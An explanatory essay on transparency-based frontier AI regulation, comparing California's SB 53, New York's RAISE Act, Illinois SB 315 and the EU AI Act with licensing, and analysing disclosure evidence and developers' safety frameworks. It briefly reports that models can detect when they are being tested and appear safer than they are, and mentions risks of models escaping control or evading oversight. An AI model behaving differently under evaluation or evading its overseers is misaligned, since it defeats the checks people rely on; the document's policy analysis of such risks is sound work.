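# Transparency-based AI regulation as an alternative to licensing

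## Licensing, disclosure and the laws now in force

Transparency-based AI regulation lets a company train and release a powerful AI model without permission if it publishes or reports specified information about the model's dangers and how it handles them. Under licensing, the main alternative, the company must first get permission from a public authority. California has the leading transparency law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable rules backed by stronger official powers.

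### What a developer must do before it may act

Licensing, registration, auditing and disclosure overlap in practice, but they differ in what a developer must do before it may act. Suppose a fictional company, Dunmore, has finished training a model and wants to open it to paying customers on 1 June.

Under a licensing rule, Dunmore sends an authority its test results and an account of its safeguards, then waits for a decision. If the authority refuses, or has not answered by 1 June, Dunmore may not release the model. Releasing it anyway is an offence, even if the model never hurts anyone. Similarly, American drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

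Registration requires much less. Dunmore files a form giving its name, its owners and a contact person, perhaps pays a fee, and may then go ahead. The authority learns who is building such models, but it has no grounds to reject a properly completed form, so Dunmore still decides when to go ahead.

An audit is an outsider's check on whether Dunmore has done what the law, or its own written policy, requires. If a law made a clean audit a condition of release, it would give the auditor roughly the power of a licensing agency. Illinois has instead adopted an annual audit requirement, so Dunmore would release its model on 1 June and the auditor would review its conduct some months later.

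Under disclosure rules, Dunmore must publish certain documents on its website by the time it deploys the model. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires publication "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so Dunmore can post its report and deploy the model at the same time. No official has to read or approve the report first. If the report is missing or materially false, the state's Attorney General can sue afterwards.

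### Frontier models and the computing threshold

These laws mainly cover frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and do not apply to most other AI. Developers need to know before building a model whether the law will cover it, and nobody can test a model's dangers before it exists. Lawmakers therefore base the threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

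The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the failed predecessor of SB 53, defined a computing cluster as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is probably more realistic.

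The computation counted under SB 53 includes later work on the model as well as the first training run. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (further training in which the model earns rewards for good outputs) has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold even though neither stage does so alone.

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. A company with an enormous model and $400 million in revenue would have to publish a short report when it released the model, covering things like supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, and report serious incidents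 to the state. It would not have to publish a safety framework, which explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. The civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules also apply only to large developers.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Where to set the threshold is part of the dispute over who gains power under each kind of regime. For now, California has its Department of Technology send the Legislature recommended changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

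### From permission to disclosure

Licensing was a mainstream proposal in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would set up a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licences. In September, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a similar outline for legislation. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models as long as they ran programmes for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. Supporters of prior approval usually argue that some harms cannot be undone once a model is released. Congress enacted neither plan. SB 53 also covers risk management, testing and incident reporting, but it does not give an agency the power to refuse developers permission.

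California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. They also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the Attorney General the full one on request.

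Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care in implementing safeguards. They could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Yearly independent audits would have started in 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

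SB 1047 would not have required a licence. Dunmore would still have released its model on 1 June, on its own judgement that the risk was reasonable. It would have owed the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance by 1 July, 30 days after release. The bill's nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, such as those on the computing threshold, but developers would not have had to submit models to it.

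SB 1047 set an outside legal standard for the release itself, which SB 53 does not. If Dunmore judged wrongly, the Attorney General could have asked a court for damages or for an order to stop. Where the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. At the $100 million minimum, a first penalty could have reached $10 million. Licensing differs in practice because the applicant must persuade the authority, whereas under SB 1047 the state would have had to persuade a judge.

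Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but that its rules had to rest on evidence.

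Both objections also apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and also ignores the setting in which people use a model. The best way to reconcile the two decisions may be to argue that a badly placed threshold does less damage when crossing it triggers a duty to publish than when it triggers audits and liability, though Newsom did not make that argument in the veto message.

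After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The group published its final report in June 2025, and the logic of SB 53 originated there. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes that logic. By that account, a government may lock in bad rules if it regulates early but leaves people exposed if it waits. The state therefore trusts the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims.

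SB 53 appears to provide few ways to check what developers disclose. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read a developer's unredacted protocol. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies for five years but doesn't give the Attorney General a similar right to see them. Some of the Carnegie writers also have professional ties to AI development or its regulation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group, has since joined the AI developer Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the state office that receives the reports.

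The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan had shifted towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, also became less demanding as it was amended. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that one version included annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. It also omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its board, and it allows 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. The state Senate gave its final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom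 presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

### The laws side by side

The duties in SB 53 depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that does property damage above $1 billion. The harm counts only if it results from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

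A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, and must summarize its risk assessments in the report that accompanies each new model. It must also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries of any assessment of risk from its internal use of models. These are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

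New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and the legislature later replaced the whole text with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeats California's definitions almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, becoming the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) presents the three statutes as a set that looks deliberately coordinated, with disclosure from California, an oversight office from New York and audits from Illinois.

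New York's law does not copy California's exactly. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it, so a vague framework would be easier to defend in California. Summaries can hide such differences. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, for example, describes the two states' framework duties as "identical".

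The Illinois dates in the table come from the engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version printed before final passage.

| Law | Who is covered | Start | Receiving authority | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | Cal OES | Framework; model reports; incident reports within 15 days; summaries on internal use; protection for employees who report dangers |
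| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state; academic research exempt | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework; model reports; incident reports within 72 hours; summaries on internal use; registration every two years |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | As in New York, with yearly registration, yearly independent audits and protection for employees |
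| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data; for systemic risk also testing, mitigation, cybersecurity and incident reports |

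One clause in the New York and Illinois texts resembles a licensing requirement. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a payment towards the cost of running the law. Judged by what Dunmore must do before 1 June, this is registration. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and neither text gives the agency power to assess a model's safety before accepting the statement. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, in addition to any other penalty that applies. That is $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to. The New York office can, however, require the statement to include other information.

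*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points to an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, even as the federal government opposes state regulation of frontier AI. The European rules go further. A provider whose model reaches the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, not only describe its approach to them. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and, in a serious enough case, order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Dunmore could still open its model in Europe on 1 June without approval, but the Commission could later order it to withdraw the model.

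## How disclosure can change what a company does

A transparency law leaves the decision to release a model with the company that built it. Disclosure therefore reduces danger only if it leads the company, or someone with influence over it, to act differently. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to corporate accounts, and describes this process as an "action cycle". A company publishes information, people use it in their decisions, and the company notices those decisions and changes its conduct.

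Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to choose cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed what people buy without reducing their risk of heart disease.

### Where the chain can break

The action cycle starts with a company that already has the information, but an AI developer often has to find it first. If Dunmore's new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, for example, Dunmore would learn this only by designing and paying for a test. A duty to publish gives it a reason to test carefully, because outsiders will read the results, but also a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass it.

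Dunmore then has to publish what it found, accurately and in useful detail. Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001, reported its finances under the oldest disclosure system in the United States, yet according to prosecutors, its executives used fraud to hide huge losses from investors.

Next, somebody has to understand the result. Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when it matters to a choice they face, reaches them while they are choosing, and is easy to understand. American employers have had to give workers safety data sheets on hazardous chemicals since 1983, but in one study workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents.

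A worker who understands the sheet may still be unable to do much except find another job or persuade a manager to buy different chemicals. Most of the people at risk from Dunmore's model aren't customers, and the customers might not want to act. A firm that uses the model to draft emails has little reason to change supplier just because a stranger could use it to grow a virus.

Finally, Dunmore has to respond by making the model safer, when it might find it cheaper to reword the report or drop the test.

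Disclosure can change what a company does even if few members of the public read it. American banks have had to disclose data on their mortgage lending since 1975, and the data now cover borrowers' race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Few people would study these data before applying for a loan, but community groups, economists and regulators did, and they found strong evidence of racial discrimination. Advocacy groups then used that evidence to press banks into lending more to disadvantaged customers. AI disclosures will probably need similar expert readers.

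### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that disclosure can change what a company does comes from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card from their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

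In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied restaurant hygiene grade cards using inspection records and confidential sales-tax data. Some cities in the county adopted the rule later than others, so they could also compare compulsory and voluntary display. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, and concluded that the cards had cut them by 20 percent.

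That last number became very influential. Fung and colleagues treated the Los Angeles scheme as a model of good disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials and commentators cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified. But when the same researchers gathered more data, the illness finding did not hold up.

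Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, the year before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling when the grades were introduced. Northern California had escaped the outbreak and had no similar decline, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on other southern counties, none of which had changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect. When they used those counties as the comparison group and relaxed a restrictive assumption in the original statistics, the benefit disappeared.

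Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply to a paper of the same title. They accepted that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly different from that in the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties too.

This seems unlikely. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) points out that southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. The supposed effect also appears across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had not yet visited many of the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. The outbreak seems to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch, and California tightened its rules on egg production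 in response.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the grades may well have changed where people ate. But the hospital figures were the main evidence that scores rose because kitchens got cleaner, rather than because inspectors became more lenient. Leniency is a real possibility, since the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung and colleagues set up, notes that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

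### Factory pollution and heart surgery

SB 53 is more like the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of toxic chemicals released by American factories, than like restaurant grades, which a public inspector decides. Both the inventory and SB 53 rely on companies to report on themselves. Congress created the inventory in 1986. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, cites a federal estimate that reported releases of the original list of chemicals fell 42 percent from their 1988 level, or nearly 1.5 billion pounds. It attributes most of the improvement to higher productivity and better technology.

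Some of the reported fall in releases may not have been real. Factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected only a small share of factories each year. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported.

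Reporting thresholds can also distort the trend. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) examined this problem with data from Massachusetts. A factory reports its releases of a chemical only if it handles more than a set amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a factory cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its releases can disappear from the database even though it pollutes almost as much as before.

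In heart surgery, disclosure seems to have hurt the people it was supposed to help. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations. Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see warning signs that the adjustment missed.

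David Dranove and colleagues (2003) studied heart surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania, using national data on elderly patients to compare the two states with the rest of the country. They found that patients were better matched to hospitals, but also that providers became more selective about whom they treated and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the study, the report cards left society worse off. If AI developers choose the tests whose results they publish, they have a similar temptation to pick tests on which they will do well.

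### The sceptics

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandatory disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that lawmakers like it because it looks cheap and few people oppose it, so the forms accumulate. Each form helps only if lawmakers pick the right facts, the company presents them properly, and a busy person reads and understands them and makes a better decision. At one point they treated the Los Angeles grades as an effective "emblem of simplification", though they have also expressed doubt about the fall in illness.

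Their argument works best against disclosures that consumers have to read alone, such as the small print in a loan agreement. The mortgage data avoided this problem because organised advocacy groups read them on other people's behalf. Safety frameworks are written for specialists, so it matters less that most ChatGPT users will never open one. But the specialists still need a way to put pressure on the company. The advocacy groups could negotiate with banks, and regulators were reading the same figures.

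Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) disputes the idea that people can govern an algorithm once they can see inside it. A person may read every line of code and still not know how a system will behave in use, and the system may change after the inspection. A company can bury the important facts among trivial ones. Disclosure also achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. Ananny and Crawford recommend studying the people and institutions around a system as well as its code.

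SB 53 partly avoids the objection about code because it requires a company to describe its procedures and risk assessments but not to publish the model's inner workings. The objection about power is harder to answer because the law doesn't let any official block a release after reading a worrying report.

### Evidence for the next law

Supporters of AI disclosure also want the information to help lawmakers decide what to require next, a purpose that doesn't depend on customers. The Toxics Release Inventory is a somewhat encouraging precedent. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that nearly all of the EPA's programme offices used the inventory's data in their work. But GAO was also reviewing a 2006 rule that let more factories file a short form instead of a detailed one, which shows how such data can become less detailed. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems are more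 likely to weaken over time than to improve.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Newsom's expert group, gives the fullest version of the argument as it applies to AI. It does not endorse any particular bill. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts looking at the same incomplete evidence disagree enormously. Some expect AI to cause society-wide harm within months, while others think such risks are decades away. This makes it hard to choose between regulating early and waiting, so the report recommends policies that generate evidence, such as required publication, access for outside researchers and incident reporting.

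Bommasani and colleagues support this with the histories of tobacco and oil. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. In both cases the companies had important evidence that the public lacked, and policy was worse as a result. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

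The two histories also show that companies can mislead people even when good evidence is available. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call transparency alone insufficient and want a "trust but verify" approach, in which independent experts check developers' claims.

The tobacco case is weaker support for mandatory publication than it first appears. The companies' internal research came to light mostly through lawsuits, and a cigarette maker that expected to have to publish every study might have commissioned fewer. Required disclosure would probably have helped, but only alongside some check on whether the companies were still researching the harms of smoking.

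Dean Ball, a policy researcher, had opposed SB 1047, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher worried about catastrophic risk, had supported it. In a joint article for *Time* in October 2024, they proposed that frontier developers should tell the public when they discover major new capabilities, including in models still under development. Developers would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, explain why they think a model is safe, and protect employees who raise concerns.

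Kokotajlo and Ball could both support disclosure without changing their minds about the danger. Early news of a dangerous capability gives governments time to respond if Kokotajlo is right, and the same disclosures should make the case for heavier regulation look weaker if Ball is. Ball later advised on the Carnegie report about SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, and he now works at OpenAI.

### How AI differs from restaurants and factories

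The Los Angeles hygiene grade sums up about a hundred criteria, and factories report their pollution in pounds, but AI has no comparable measure. Bommasani and colleagues describe current testing methods as immature, with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do. As a result, two developers can report on the same danger in ways that can't be compared. A letter grade for each model would be easier to read, but knowledge about AI is both disputed and changing quickly, and Fung and colleagues warn that such ratings confuse people in either case.

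An honest developer may also publish misleading safety test results. Bommasani and colleagues cite new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, and a model that does so may appear safer during the test than it does afterwards.

Disclosure can work faster through customers than through legislation. A diner who sees a C grade can eat somewhere else that evening, and a restaurant that loses customers can clean up before its next inspection. Using disclosure to gather evidence for new laws takes longer, because a legislature has to receive the information, agree on what it means and pass a law. Developers may have replaced the model by then, and some harms could occur before anyone reacts.

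It will also be hard to tell whether disclosure is working. Ho and colleagues turned to the Los Angeles data because they were planning a trial of restaurant grading around Seattle. They found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that the trial would have struggled to detect even a 20 percent fall. Catastrophes caused by AI should be far rarer than food poisoning, so a few years without one would be almost no evidence that SB 53 had prevented any. Researchers will have to look for earlier effects, such as whether developers run more tests or delay a release after a bad result.

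## Safety frameworks that developers write for themselves

Large AI developers use safety frameworks to define which test results are bad enough to delay a release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. These voluntary frameworks became a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

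*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six developers, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised safety frameworks at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit but had not published them. SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks but lets them decide most of the content.

### What the framework must cover

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics (California *Business and Professions Code* section 22757.12). If Dunmore is large enough to qualify, it must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them. It must also describe the mitigations it applies in response, such as filters that block questions about weapons, and explain how it reviews the test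 results and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

Dunmore must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, how it responds to serious incidents, and the internal governance meant to ensure that it follows these processes. It must explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models, which are the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. It must address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Finally, it must state how it takes account of national, international and industry standards, and when it updates the framework.

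None of the ten topics has a minimum standard. For example, Dunmore has to describe how it "approaches" using outside evaluators, and it could probably cover the topic by saying that it hires them when its own staff see a need. Its firmest obligation is to comply with whatever framework it writes.

Dunmore must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 doesn't define "material", set a test for whether the justification is good, or require Dunmore to list what changed. Dunmore also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

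### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate text has the same ten topics, yearly review and 30-day rule, and differs mainly in that it requires more detail. New York's original act went further and prohibited deployments that posed risks of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The replacement dropped that ban, so New York, like California, now relies mainly on each company's own framework to determine which releases are too dangerous.

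In the EU, a provider can sign a code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) adds that they must assess the framework at least every twelve months and send the office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed.

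European providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain, so a provider that fully follows a weak framework may still be breaking the law. In California, a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has largely met the framework duty.

### Two frameworks and one test result

Suppose Dunmore has a rival of the same size, also fictional, called Harrow. Each company asks 50 volunteers with no scientific training to plan the production of a dangerous virus using only a search engine, and another 50 to do it with help from its new model. At both companies, experts judge 4 plans from the first group workable and 10 from the second. Access to the model has made volunteers two and a half times as likely to produce a workable plan.

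Dunmore promises in its framework that if a model at least doubles the rate of workable plans, the company will not release it until outside testers have made 1,000 attempts to get around its safeguards and succeeded fewer than 10 times. Harrow has promised to apply "appropriate mitigations" if a model provides "meaningful uplift" to malicious users, and says it may consider a delay. Outside testers then make 1,000 attempts to get around each model's safeguards, and succeed 40 times with each.

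Both companies release their models anyway. California's Attorney General could make the case against Dunmore with arithmetic, because 10 is more than twice 4, and 40 successful attacks are more than the framework allows. Against Harrow, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that a rise from 8 to 20 percent is "meaningful" and that safeguards which hold 96 percent of the time are not "appropriate". Harrow could reply that 40 of the 50 volunteers using its model still failed.

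Both models pose the same danger to the public, but only Dunmore has clearly broken the law. Dunmore's precise framework would have held back a dangerous model if the company had kept its promise. But Dunmore would also have lost customers to Harrow while it waited, so its lawyers have good reason to recommend Harrow's wording next time.

Dunmore could also change the threshold from "doubles" to "triples", release the model and publish a justification arguing that the old threshold was too cautious. SB 53 leaves it unclear whether Dunmore could rely on the new threshold before publishing it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, even though each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

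### How precise the real frameworks are

Real frameworks contain a lot of language like Harrow's. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They scored each one from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

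Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54 percent.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for setting numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Many used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining them. No company scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

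One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is more precise. It applies when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. Most promises to halt development were weaker. Even xAI, one of the four highest scorers on halting development, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

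Low scores don't show that the companies behave badly. Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately ambitious benchmark and graded only the documents, so a careful company with a short framework would score poorly. A company can also score well for promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite committing to share evaluation results.

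The rankings also depend heavily on what the assessor counts. Meta scored 21 percent in this study and Google DeepMind 20, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The finding about vague wording seems more reliable than the rankings because anyone can check it against the texts. Companies wrote these frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the study can't show what the law achieved.

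### How companies change their promises

Companies often revise their frameworks. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure how much of the change a reader could learn from the company's own explanation. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, covering 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was involved, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

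For eight of the twelve revisions, the company had published some account of what it had changed. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 140 of them and gave no indication of another 118. For the remaining 134, a reader could learn that a type of commitment had changed, but not in which direction or how. Zhu reports two rates of "silent" revision: a strict rate of 64 percent, which includes both the unannounced and the partly announced changes, and a lenient rate of 30 percent, which includes only the unannounced ones.

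Some of the changes would matter a great deal to anyone enforcing a framework. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI development, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rate in 2020–2024. It removed the number and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", though its announcement described such definitions as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

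About 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Counting those, about 250 changes strengthened or added a commitment and 230 weakened, removed or relocated one. These counts don't reflect how much each commitment matters, so they can't show whether the frameworks became safer overall.

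Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the rates were similar, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies mentioned the general area of a change about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make clear that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one.

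These numbers depend on difficult judgements. Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 percent to 30, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. Two other Claude models then classified a sample of fifty changes and often disagreed with Zhu about when an announcement was clear enough, though their strict rates were within six percentage points of Zhu's. It seems safe to conclude that companies explain a large share of their changes poorly, but not to rely on the exact share.

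SB 53's duty to justify changes has not visibly helped so far. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five after. There is also no sign that the law made companies weaken their commitments faster, as Dunmore's example might suggest. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78 percent before the law to 72 percent after. Both comparisons include too few revisions to show much about cause and effect.

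A company's justification can satisfy SB 53 without identifying what changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. Publishing a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, would meet most of this requirement. Zhu traced one Anthropic revision with a redline, which marked all five material changes, while the written notes left two of them unclear or unmentioned. Even the redline did not make clear whether those two changes strengthened or weakened the policy.

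### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known change to a framework is Anthropic's gradual retreat from its promise to stop if its safety measures fell behind. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the models' level of capability. According to Zhu, the second version, in October 2024, replaced that passage with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Anthropic's changelog did not mention the change.

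The May 2025 version kept a more specific pledge. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed Anthropic's stricter security standard, the company would pause training until it had put that standard in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic instead promised to delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, and only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are taking the same precautions, but it no longer promises to stop if a less careful rival is close behind.

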